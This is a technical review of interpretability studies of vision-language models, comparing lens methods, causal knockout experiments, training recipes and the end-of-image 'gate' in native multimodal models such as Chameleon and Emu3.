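| Logit lens, later layers | 60–80% | Rises only with CLIP | Rises with CLIP and DINOv2, not with SigLIP |
| LatentLens | Mostly 60–85%, about 53% in the last layer of some variants | Mostly 60–85% | Mostly 60–85% |

Each point on these curves comes from 100 patches. If the true share is 70%, sampling alone can move the result about 9 percentage points either way, so small differences within the LatentLens row may be due to chance. The differences in the embedding lens row are too large to be explained by sampling.

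### How a method can create a difference between models

A lens gives a high score only if the visual token has a direction related to the image and the reference vectors use roughly the same direction for the same content. A low score could mean that either condition fails. Qwen2 scores much lower than OLMo under the embedding lens, but LatentLens finds readable content in both. The gap is therefore better explained by how well each backbone's embedding table fits its visual tokens than by Qwen2 processing images in a less language-like form.

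The ranking of models can reverse. The tuned lens improves on the logit lens by first correcting each layer's activation with a trained linear map, $\hat{h} = h + Wh + b$. The figures below are averages over layers for four of the nine models.

| Encoder and backbone | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OLMo-7B | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |
| SigLIP, Qwen2-7B | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
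| DINOv2, Llama 3 8B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| SigLIP, Llama 3 8B | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |

The CLIP and OLMo model is almost five times as interpretable as the DINOv2 and Llama 3 model when measured with the logit lens, but slightly less interpretable when measured with LatentLens.

The tuned lens lowered three of the four scores, although it was designed to correct a mismatch between intermediate layers and the output. This may be because it is trained to match the word the model would predict at the same position after the last layer. VLM training scores predictions only at text positions, so the model isn't trained to predict a sensible word at visual positions. When it does predict one there, it may be the next word. For example, when Krojer and colleagues showed a model a picture of written text, the logit lens returned "potato" at a patch where LatentLens returned "couch".

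LatentLens has two advantages that could inflate its scores. First, its candidates all come from descriptions of images, whereas the other two lenses search the whole vocabulary and sometimes return code such as ".isRequired". Restricting the other lenses to the 26,862 vocabulary entries found in the descriptions would show how much this matters. Second, the judge sees whole words from LatentLens, even when the match is to a fragment of a word.

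Two of the paper's ablations, both with CLIP and OLMo, help interpret the LatentLens scores. After 100 steps of training, only 12% of visual tokens counted as interpretable, so lucky matches are fairly rare. But when Krojer and colleagues trained the connector only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object is, the score was still 38%. The interpretable tokens matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background".

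In another ablation, two versions of the CLIP and OLMo model that differed only in their random seed shared an average of 2.5 of the five best-matching tokens for the same patch. Two models with different designs would have to share clearly fewer than that before their disagreement was evidence that design matters.

### Early visual tokens resemble mid-layer text

LatentLens can also show which layer's text a visual token most resembles. In the model with SigLIP and OLMo, visual tokens at the input mostly matched text from layer 8, not from the earliest layers as one would expect. With SigLIP and Qwen2, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap. The layer numbers are approximate because the stored text comes only from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end, so a true best match at layer 11 would appear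 as 8 or 16.

They attribute this to the encoder, which has already combined information from across the image, so a visual token enters the language model in a state that text tokens reach only after several layers. Visual tokens then change little. Their cosine similarity to their own input often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4.

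The length of the vectors may contribute. Visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, and the longest ones in Llama 3 and Qwen2 have entries about 100 times as large as those in OLMo. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and adding a short vector to a very long one hardly changes the long one's direction. This fits the differences between backbones. OLMo's visual tokens start to match text from their own layer at around layer 8, while Llama 3's stay closest to text from one fixed layer throughout.

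In all six off-the-shelf models that Krojer and colleagues tested, visual tokens at the input also resemble text from later layers, but how much later varies. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers trained the backbone on images, visual tokens at the input are closest to text from layer 4, and from layer 1 onwards they match text from roughly their own layer. So the general pattern seems to transfer between models, but the specific range of layers 8 to 16 does not.

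### Why Molmo scores so high

LatentLens scores vary much more among the off-the-shelf models than among the nine controlled ones. Molmo-7B-D averages 86% and Molmo-72B averages 78%. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B score between 55% and 62%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B score between 33% and 35%.

Neither of the two Molmo models among the six has an OLMo backbone, although Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to one. Such a backbone would make the two models similar to three of the nine controlled ones. According to the developer's model card, the Allen Institute for AI's *Molmo 7B D 0924*, Molmo-7B-D builds on Qwen2-7B. The institute names Qwen2-72B as the base model for Molmo-72B. Its *Molmo 7B-O* describes a version that does have an OLMo backbone, but that version was not among the six.

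With the correction, the original backbone can't explain the gap of at least 24 points between Molmo-7B-D and Qwen2-VL-7B, because both started from the same language model. Training data is a better candidate, since Molmo learned from PixMo, which also supplied the captions for the nine controlled models. With the embedding lens, 70% of Molmo-72B's visual tokens were rated interpretable, compared with less than 20% for the controlled models with Qwen2-7B. A poor fit with the embedding table is therefore not common to all Qwen2 models, although these two backbones also differ tenfold in size.

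Similar caution applies to a comparison by Neo and colleagues, who used the logit lens to count how many of an object's visual tokens decoded to the name of its class. At the best layer for each image, 23.7% did in LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. With LatentLens, LLaVA-1.5 and the larger Qwen2-VL-7B score about the same. The 2B model may be less readable, but accepting only the class name also excludes synonyms and Chinese words, which could lower a Qwen model's score more. Neo and colleagues also found some matches in Qwen2-VL's early layers and suggested that a cross-attention connector might be responsible, but Qwen2-VL's connector is an MLP that merges patches.

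None of these scores shows that a model uses the readable content. Krojer and colleagues did not test how removing or changing visual tokens affects the answers, which they list as a limitation. Similar readability also does not guarantee similar performance. The DINOv2 models' visual tokens were about as interpretable as the others', but their captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP.

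### Two accounts of LLaVA

Causal methods can also give conflicting results, even for a single model. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA factual questions about images, such as which city a building is in. For the corrupted run, they replaced the words that refer to the image, changing "this building" to "Taj Mahal", and left the image unchanged. They then restored clean activations layer by layer and measured how much of the original answer's probability recovered.

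The MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects. When Vicuna, the backbone, answered text versions of the questions, the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7, and effects appeared only when the researchers restored five layers at a time. They concluded that VLMs retrieve facts earlier than language models do.

To trace how the image reaches these layers, Basu and colleagues calculated what each visual token adds to the last word of "this building" through attention. The largest contributions came from visual tokens 540 to 576, in the first attention layer. They suggested that these tokens might summarise the image but left this for others to test. The ICLR Blogposts review reported this suggestion as a finding.

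Neo and colleagues tested it on object questions, such as "What is on the bed?". They blocked attention from the rest of the image to the last row of visual tokens, first in groups of about ten layers and then in all layers. Performance did not change.

| | Basu and colleagues | Neo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recalling a fact about something in the image | Naming an object in the image |
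| Intervention | Change words in the question, restore activations | Block attention between chosen positions |
| Measure | Probability of the original answer; size of attention contributions for the late visual tokens | Performance relative to the intact model |
| Evidence about late visual tokens | They contribute most in the first attention layer | They don't need to collect information from other visual tokens |

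The last row of the table shows that the two studies tested different things. The visual tokens reach the first attention layer straight from the connector, so if tokens 540 to 576 already contain a summary there, CLIP must have produced it. Neo and colleagues stopped the backbone from adding a summary to the last row of visual tokens, but they didn't remove anything CLIP had already put there. They also covered only part of the range, because that row starts at token 553. A more direct test would replace tokens 540 to 576 with average vectors, or block the question from attending to them.

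The claim about early retrieval has its own weakness. LLaVA's visual tokens don't depend on the question, so restoring them changes nothing, and this method can detect effects only at the replaced words and after them. Those words also differ in the comparison with Vicuna. In a text question they are a name such as "Space Needle", which the model has to combine from several tokens, and this could take a few extra layers whether or not there is an image.

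Basu and colleagues supported their account by editing one early MLP to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Edits to later layers worked less well. This shows that early MLPs are an effective place to change an answer, but the model may not normally store the fact there.

Neo and colleagues argue that the last position takes object information directly from the object's visual tokens in the middle and late layers. When they replaced those tokens and their immediate neighbours (33 tokens on average) with an average vector, the object disappeared from 72% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. The 72% seems to come from a small fraction of the dataset's 4,318 images, since all the object-token results in this test are multiples of 1/39.

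This is compatible with the finding by Kravets and colleagues that, with CLIP, the strongest signal for an object is usually outside its patches, because information can be necessary without being the strongest signal. Replacing only the object's own tokens removed the object from just 33% of descriptions, so some of the information was in the patches around it.

The knockout results are consistent with both accounts. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position. Performance fell to 82% of its original level when they did this in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% when they did it in all layers. But when they replaced the same tokens with averages, 87% of the correct answers to the same questions became wrong. So for many questions, the information was in those tokens but could reach the answer by another route. That route could well run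 through the words of the question, as Basu and colleagues proposed for factual recall. They also found that the middle layers, mainly 16 and 17, carry information from those words to the last position.

### Do early layers contain readable visual tokens?

The third disagreement is between LatentLens and SAEs. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* connected a frozen CLIP to a frozen Gemma 2 2B with a trained linear layer, then applied existing SAEs, trained on text, to the visual tokens at every layer. The study measured reconstruction error, the share of active features, and whether GPT-4o judged that the description of any of the three strongest features matched something in the image. All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. The study concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers.

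LatentLens found readable visual tokens from the input onwards, whereas the SAE results are poor until layer 18. The two results are compatible in early layers because an SAE represents the text features of only one layer. If visual tokens in layer 2 resemble text from layer 10, the SAE for layer 2 will reconstruct them badly, while LatentLens will find the match. The Mid-Layer Leap therefore predicts poor SAE results in early layers. It doesn't fully explain why they last until layer 18, since visual tokens in OLMo match text from their own layer much sooner.

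Vector length could explain part of the rest. The reconstruction error is a squared distance, so a vector 10 times as long has 100 times the error even if the SAE captures the same proportion of the vector, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. The feature descriptions avoid this problem, but they cover only the three strongest features in the whole image, which may come from a few unusual tokens, while LatentLens samples patches at random.

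Nobody has compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B. A direct test of the explanation would be to rescale visual tokens from an early layer to the length of text tokens, then apply the SAE from a middle layer to them. The choice of method also seems to matter a great deal with Llama. Most visual tokens were interpretable under LatentLens throughout Llama 3 8B, but Kravets and colleagues saw no convergence with text SAE features in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

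## Training data, frozen parts and training from scratch

Krojer and colleagues froze the backbones of their nine models, but most developers also train the backbone on images, and a few don't start from a text model at all. Much of the evidence about these choices comes from accuracy tests, and only a few studies have examined the models' internals.

### What each type of data teaches

Image-caption pairs teach a model which words go with which visual content, and the source of the captions affects performance. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) describe Idefics2, a VLM from Hugging Face, in *What matters when building vision-language models?* The average score was 49.8 when they trained on the descriptions that websites attach to their images and 52.9 when they trained on captions generated by another model.

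Interleaved documents are web pages with the pictures left in place between the paragraphs. A page about cats might show a black cat after the paragraph on coat colours, and the model has to predict the next paragraph from both the text and the picture. Idefics2 learned from a collection of these documents with 350 million images and 115 billion text tokens. According to Laurençon and colleagues, the backbone keeps its language abilities when trained on such documents and learns to handle several images at once. The documents also improved question answering more than any other data, especially when the prompt contained worked examples.

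Training on scanned documents improves a model's ability to read text in images, but raising the image resolution can improve it more. Without any scanned documents, raising the resolution from 384 to 768 pixels increased Idefics2's score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, from 22.6 to 42.9. Adding scanned documents then increased it to 49.9. A difference in reading ability between two models may therefore come from resolution as well as training data.

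Instruction data teach a model to answer questions in the expected form, and the training loss usually covers only the answer. Idefics2's developers combined 50 datasets for this stage. The resulting model followed the benchmarks' style of very short answers so closely that the developers added a few hundred training steps on dialogues.

The form of the answers in the training data can change how a model responds. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained only a connector between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model. Every answer in their instruction data had an empty reasoning section, and the resulting model stopped writing out its reasoning. Since the language model's weights had not changed, the visual tokens must have caused this. A visual token on the cat's ear can therefore push the language model towards a style of answering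 as well as carry information about the cat. Someone using a lens to look for words about the picture would miss this effect.

The same study tested whether training on single images alone teaches a model to compare several. On tasks that require such comparison, GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters, scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that comparison across images doesn't emerge from single-image training. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a second frozen model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 46.9% with the images and 38.1% without them. GLM-5.2 also failed to give a readable answer to 44.5% of these questions, so its score may be a poor measure of whether it could compare the images.

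### Which parts developers train

At each stage, developers choose whether to update the encoder, the connector and the backbone. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an option between freezing a part and training it fully. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 64$, the correction has about 524,000 numbers, 3% as many as $W$.

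The three recipes below show how much practice varies. LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe is different again.

| Model | Stage | Encoder | Connector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 (2024) | Pretraining on interleaved documents and captions, later also scanned documents | LoRA | Trained | LoRA |
| Kuo and colleagues' model (2025) | 1. Captions | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| | 2. Detailed captions, 3. instructions | Trained | Trained | Trained |
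| GLM-5.2 with added vision (2026) | 1. Conversations about images, 2. reinforcement learning on maths problems shown as images | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |

Encoders described as "trained" can differ widely in how much training changed them. In the Mistral version of their model, Kuo and colleagues set the encoder's learning rate in the later stages to a tenth of the backbone's and a twenty-fifth of the connector's. Their encoder may therefore have stayed close to the original SigLIP, even though they unfroze it.

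A large advantage of a frozen backbone for interpretability is that it computes exactly what the original language model computes on a text-only prompt, so all findings about how that model processes text still hold. If developers update the backbone, even with LoRA, researchers have to check whether those findings remain true.

### How freezing changes the comparison between connectors

Laurençon and colleagues tested the connector and the choice of what to freeze together. They joined SigLIP to Mistral 7B using either cross-attention layers or a resampler that put visual tokens into the text sequence. They trained each version for 6,000 steps and averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

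| Connector | Encoder and backbone frozen | Encoder and backbone tuned with LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention layers | 66.7 | 67.3 | 0.6 |
| Resampler and visual tokens | 60.3 | 69.5 | 9.2 |

Cross-attention performs better when the other parts are frozen, but visual tokens perform better when those parts are tuned. The gain from tuning differs by 8.6 points between the two designs. The paper's text gives the gain for visual tokens as 12.9 points, which doesn't match its table.

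Cross-attention probably did better in the frozen models because its layers sit throughout the backbone, so they can adjust how the image affects each depth even when everything else is frozen, while a resampler can only change the input to the first layer. Cross-attention also has more trainable weights. The same group's *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports 2.5 billion new parameters for cross-attention and 740 million for the resampler design. Cross-attention's lead among the frozen models could therefore be due to its greater capacity, although that can't explain why it fell behind after tuning.

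"Tuned" here means tuned with LoRA. Laurençon and colleagues used LoRA because training became unstable when they unfroze all the weights of the model with visual tokens, and lower learning rates didn't help.

A 2025 result points the other way. Kuo and colleagues trained every part of a model with separate cross-attention layers, and it beat an ordinary self-attention model on seven of eight benchmarks (64.1% against 61.8% on GQA, for example). But the comparison is less direct, because the cross-attention model had 9.0 billion parameters instead of about 7.6 billion, and its visual tokens appear to have attended only to themselves, as in the group's main design.

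These studies measured accuracy, and nobody seems to have compared the attention heads of the four Idefics2 variants. If mechanisms depend on the same combination of choices as accuracy does, comparing a frozen cross-attention model with a tuned LLaVA can't separate the effect of cross-attention from the effect of freezing. This adds another confound to the contrast between BLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

### What an unmodified language model does with an image

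Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected the text model GLM-5.2 to an image encoder without training GLM-5.2 itself on images. The encoder, taken from the VLM Kimi K2.6, has 417 million parameters, and the connector has 50 million. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, the combined model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. The text alone was therefore enough for about three quarters of its score, so two VLMs with similar scores on such a test may still differ in how well they use images.

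Their training method also produced a direct measurement of how two families of language models differ. To avoid starting with a random connector, they took one that already worked with Kimi and tried to translate its outputs. They used the vocabulary entries that both language models share to fit a linear map plus a constant:

$$\min_{W,\,c} \frac{\sum_{t} \lVert W e_t^{\text{Kimi}} + c - e_t^{\text{new}} \rVert^2}{\sum_{t} \lVert e_t^{\text{new}} \rVert^2}.$$

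This error would be close to 0 if the two embedding tables differed only by a change of axes. For the Qwen3 models, it was between 0.77 and 0.89. This is evidence against strong universality, the idea that separately trained networks converge on the same representations, in the input table, although deeper layers could still be more alike. A simple linear mapping of this kind probably won't make a steering vector from one backbone work in another.

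The logit lens gave the same impression in GLM-5.2 as in LLaVA. On a photograph of a dog on grass, "dog" became the top word at the dog's patches only in the middle layers. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues then used a Jacobian lens, which differentiates a word's final logit with respect to an activation to account for the effect of the remaining layers. With this method, "dog" was the top word from layer 12 of 78. They conclude that the encoder and connector supply the concepts and the backbone mainly translates them into vocabulary.

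A probe on the connector's output supports part of this. It separated object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and no later layer improved on that by more than 0.03. But telling an object from its background is easier than recognising a dog, so the probe doesn't show that the concept "dog" was already in the connector's output.

### What tuning changed in Vicuna

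LLaVA's developers did update the backbone, and Vicuna, the model they started from, is available for comparison. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* compared the attention heads of the two models on 1,000 questions about the colours of animals. The text version of a question began with a sentence such as "Dog is brown", and the image version used the photograph on which that sentence was based. To measure the importance of a head, the study added its output $o$ to the last position's residual stream $h$ and recorded how much the correct colour $b$ gained:

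$$S = \log p(b \mid h + o) - \log p(b \mid h).$$

Vicuna and LLaVA shared eight of their ten most important heads on text questions, and the other two were in the other model's top 20. Each model has 1,024 heads, so two random selections of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Within LLaVA, text and image questions also shared eight of their top ten heads. So for this task, the important heads were mostly at the same positions (such as layer 19, head 6) after tuning, as expected for two models with the same starting weights.

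The study also concludes that tuning strengthened Vicuna's existing abilities. Its main evidence is that layer 19, head 6 rose from 6.2% to 19.4% of the total importance. But both numbers come from LLaVA, the first on text questions and the second on image questions, so the increase shows an effect of the input, not of tuning. On text questions, where the two models can be compared, the top ten heads had shares between 3.1% and 8.6% in both models. The results therefore show that tuning preserved these heads, but not that it strengthened them.

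Vicuna can't take images, so the baseline for the image questions could come from LLaVA after its first training stage, when it has a working connector and an unmodified Vicuna. If head 6 already had a 19% share at that point, later tuning did not cause it.

The importance score measures only what a head adds directly to the answer at the last position, so it would miss a head that moves colour information to the word "cat" for later layers to use. Tuning could have changed such heads without affecting the top ten.

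### A single token as a gate

Chameleon and Emu3 have no text-only starting point to compare them with. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares these native multimodal models with four that start from a pretrained language model: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral 12B, Janus and VILA-U. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images. In all six models, an end-of-image token separates the visual tokens from the text. Because attention is causal, this token is the first position outside the image that can attend to all of it.

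Serra and colleagues first measured how similar image and text activations are by calculating the median cosine similarity between them at each layer for 10,000 captioned photographs. In Chameleon it stayed below 0.10 throughout. In LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Emu3 also started at about 0.2 but fell to 0 in the last layers. When an algorithm grouped the activations without image or text labels, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image or only text activations, while the late layers of LLaVA-OneVision had mixed groups. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U behaved like LLaVA-OneVision.

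Image and text start out far apart in adapter-type models too. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found, as Krojer and colleagues did, that visual tokens in these models are further along than text at the input and then change little. The gap later closes in only one of the two groups. Closing it doesn't seem to require a backbone trained on images, since the similarity between image and text in the frozen GLM-5.2 rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 in layer 77. However, that figure compares the average visual token with the average text token. Averaging removes what is particular to each token and leaves what they share, so 0.91 can't be compared with LLaVA-OneVision's 0.5.

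If the two types of activation stay apart, image information must cross over somewhere. Serra and colleagues showed the models 10,000 animal photographs followed by "This animal is a", and calculated what share of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt goes to each position $j$:

$$f_j^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{C\,|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i > N} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $N$ is the position of the end-of-image token, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads, and $C$ makes the shares in each layer add up to 1. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% in layers 2 to 6 and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3 it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision it received 10% to 20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% after that.

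Attention alone doesn't show that a position holds information, so the study also examined the activations there. For each photograph, it found the 30 others with the most similar activations at the same position and measured what share showed the same kind of animal. At the end-of-image token, the share was above 0.4 in Chameleon and above 0.25 in Emu3 (chance is about 0.01). In both models, the visual tokens held information about the kind of animal in early layers and gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the visual tokens kept it, with a share above 0.4, while the share at the end-of-image token fell below 0.1.

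### What happens when the gate is blocked or edited

The causal evidence comes from attention knockout, in which Serra and colleagues stopped text positions from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the visual tokens before it. They scored captions of MS-COCO photographs by agreement with human captions, and VQAv2 answers by accuracy.

| Model | Captions, intact | End-of-image token blocked | Visual tokens blocked | VQAv2, intact | End-of-image token blocked | Visual tokens blocked |
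|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Chameleon loses over 90% of its captioning score without one token, while the four models with pretrained backbones lose almost nothing. The larger Chameleon-34B's score falls from 0.47 to 0.01.

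Emu3 fits less well. The paper says that blocking the supposed gate cuts its performance by roughly half across tasks, but on VQAv2 the drop is only 16%, and blocking the visual tokens does more damage. VQAv2 is a weak test of this, since Pixtral and VILA-U still score almost 0.4 with the visual tokens blocked, presumably because many questions can be guessed from their wording. Even so, visual information in Emu3 seems to pass through a wide gate and through other routes as well.

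In Chameleon-7B, the last visual token receives 66% to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers, yet contains almost no information about the animal. According to the paper, blocking such tokens has no noticeable effect, but its own results show Chameleon-7B's caption score falling from 0.48 to 0.32. Blocking a token that receives this much attention may disrupt the attention heads regardless of what the token contains. In Chameleon-34B, blocking the last visual token had almost no effect.

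The steering experiment is the most convincing part of the study, because it changes an answer in a predictable direction instead of just breaking the model. Serra and colleagues formed ten pairs of animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl. They copied the end-of-image activation from a photograph of one animal into a run with the other, one layer at a time, and compared the resulting word probabilities $q$ with those for the copied animal, $p$:

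$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i).$$

The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical. It rose sharply about 30% of the way through the network and peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The edit made the copied animal more likely than the one in the photograph in at most about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The same edit had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision, so an intervention that works in one VLM may not work in another.

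### Possible causes of the gate

Serra and colleagues propose three causes that act together: the models learn to produce images, they have no text-only starting point, and their tokenisers capture low-level detail instead of meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three properties, so they can't show which one matters. The other four models help separate the causes to some extent.

| Model | Starts from a text model | How images enter | Produces images | Gate |
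|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | No | Discrete codes from a VQ-GAN | Yes | Yes |
| Emu3 | No | Discrete codes from a VQ-GAN | Yes | Partly |
| VILA-U | Llama 2 7B | Discrete codes that include text-aligned features | Yes | No |
| Janus | DeepSeek-LLM 1.3B | SigLIP vectors, with a separate path for producing images | Yes | No |
| Pixtral 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Vectors from Mistral's own encoder | No | No |
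| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | SigLIP vectors | No | No |

Producing images is not enough to create a gate, because VILA-U and Janus both produce images without one. VILA-U is the better evidence, since Janus keeps the images it reads and the images it produces on separate paths. VILA-U's training loss also covers its image codes, yet its visual tokens pass information directly to the text. This weakens an otherwise plausible explanation for Chameleon's gate, which is that predicting the next piece of the image might leave no room in a visual token's late layers for what the text needs, so the end-of-image token holds it instead.

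VILA-U also rules out discrete codes as a sufficient cause. But its codes build on features that already match text, whereas a VQ-GAN learns to reconstruct the image, so low-level codes remain a possible cause.

Mistral trained Pixtral's encoder from scratch instead of starting from CLIP or SigLIP, so a model can evidently do without a gate even if its encoder wasn't trained on captions the way those two were. The low-level codes could still contain text-like features, though, because an encoder that serves a language model may learn them anyway.

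The remaining explanations are the lack of initial text-only pretraining, the low-level image codes, or both, possibly together with image generation. Two new models would separate these explanations. One would add VQ-GAN codes to a pretrained text model, and the other would be trained from scratch on images and text, with SigLIP vectors as the image input. Serra and colleagues say they did not test native models with continuous, higher-level encoders.

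The Emu3 result may also reflect fine-tuning. Emu3's developers released one version for producing images and another for understanding them. To get a model that does both, Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-producing version with LoRA on 187,500 examples. Emu3 could have learned much of its route from image to text in this short training, and a single token might be the easiest route to learn quickly. Repeating the knockout on the released understanding version would test this. Until then, the clearest evidence for the gate comes from two sizes of Chameleon, which share a design and a developer.

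A second fine-tuning experiment shows that the architecture does not make the gate inevitable. Serra and colleagues trained Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text. Afterwards, the models performed almost as well without that token as with it. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, they still depended on it. The models trained with the token hidden kept the same discrete codes, so such codes don't force information through one position. The experiment shows that a second route can develop, but the models might still use the gate instead when the text has access to the token.

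### Newer models called native

No one seems to have published a repeat of the end-of-image test on a native model newer than Emu3. One obstacle is that "native" is now used more loosely. A survey, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), includes Kimi K2.5, which has a separate vision encoder. *PACE* (2026) uses "native" for models without an encoder, but builds its own model from the pretrained text model Qwen3-1.7B and freezes that backbone in the first of four training stages. Neither model has Chameleon's combination of properties, so the label alone is no reason to expect a gate.

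*PACE* does report a difference that a gate might explain. When its developers discarded 75% of the visual tokens in stages through the network, their own model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose by 1.4%, while Qwen3-VL's fell by 11.9%. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, their model's score fell by 9.7% and Qwen3-VL's by 43.7%. If another position had already collected the image information, discarding visual tokens would do little harm. But raw patches may simply be more redundant than an encoder's vectors, which is the developers' explanation. Blocking the end-of-image token in the same models would distinguish the two explanations.

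*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating a cause by varying the image tokeniser in models that read and produce both images and text. It measures the losses for each direction and finds that a tokeniser that reconstructs images accurately doesn't necessarily produce codes that are easy for the model to learn. The study doesn't examine internal mechanisms, but running the knockout on its models would show whether a gate appears with only some tokenisers.

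## Findings that recur across different models

When a finding recurs in several VLMs, the models sometimes share only a rough order of events, sometimes a function, and occasionally a location. The best-supported candidate for a recurring finding is that image and text combine mainly in the middle layers of the backbone. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* tested this on LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (4B and 8B), InternVL2-8B, Cambrian-8B and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B.

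These seven models represent five designs, but the designs are quite different. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on about 1.2 million examples, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 on more than 100 million. Cambrian-8B has several frozen encoders and a connector that uses learned queries to compress their outputs. Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention.

### Removing the image from different layers

The researchers used two interventions on the adapter-type models. Attention knockout stopped text positions from attending to visual tokens in a chosen range of layers. Layer skipping did the same and also stopped the visual tokens from changing. For a range from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell'$, it set

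$$h_i^{(\ell')} = h_i^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every visual position } i.$$

They averaged performance over six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each, and rescaled the average so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with no image in any layer scores 0.

Skipping the first six layers left every model above 0.9. Performance kept falling as the researchers skipped more layers, and reached the no-image level about halfway through the network. They also skipped five layers at a time, which lowered performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Removing the image from only the first or last few layers had little effect.

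On text-only questions, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers brought scores close to chance. This difference fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens at the input already resemble text from later layers. But the comparison is uneven, because skipping layers for an image leaves the processing of the question intact, while skipping them for a text-only prompt disrupts the processing of the whole prompt.

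Three further measurements also pointed to the middle layers. The first used photographs from ten classes and checked how many of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours, judged by activations at the last position, belonged to the same class. The second trained a linear probe to read the answer to a multiple-choice question. The third compared image prompts with versions in which a caption replaced the image. For each image prompt $i$, the researchers found its nearest neighbour among the other image prompts and looked up the rank $r_i$ of that neighbour among the text versions:

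$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

This score, the information imbalance, is close to 0 if the two sets of activations have the same neighbours and averages 1 if they are unrelated. The percentages in the table are normalised depths.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the backbone | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| Skipping does most damage | 8 (25%) | 16 (44%) | 12 (38%) |
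| Photographs of one class are closest together | 12 (38%) | 20 (56%) | 16 (50%) |
| Probe accuracy stops rising | 14 (44%) | 20 (56%) | 16 (50%) |
| Image and text prompts are most alike | 6–13 (19–41%) | 16–22 (44–61%) | 8–13 (25–41%) |

In all three models, skipping layers does the most damage about four layers before the point where classes separate best, and probe accuracy levels off at that point or soon after. The depths differ between models, and normalising them doesn't remove the difference because the three backbones have almost the same number of layers. LLaVA's most sensitive layers are only a quarter of the way up, so "middle" describes them only loosely.

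The models also differ in what happens before image and text combine. In LLaVA, skipping and knockout do damage in the same layers, so the backbone seems to process the image and pass it to the text at the same time. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B has a separate stage between layers 6 and 12, where knockout is harmless but skipping does a lot of damage, so the visual tokens are changing in ways the text later depends on.

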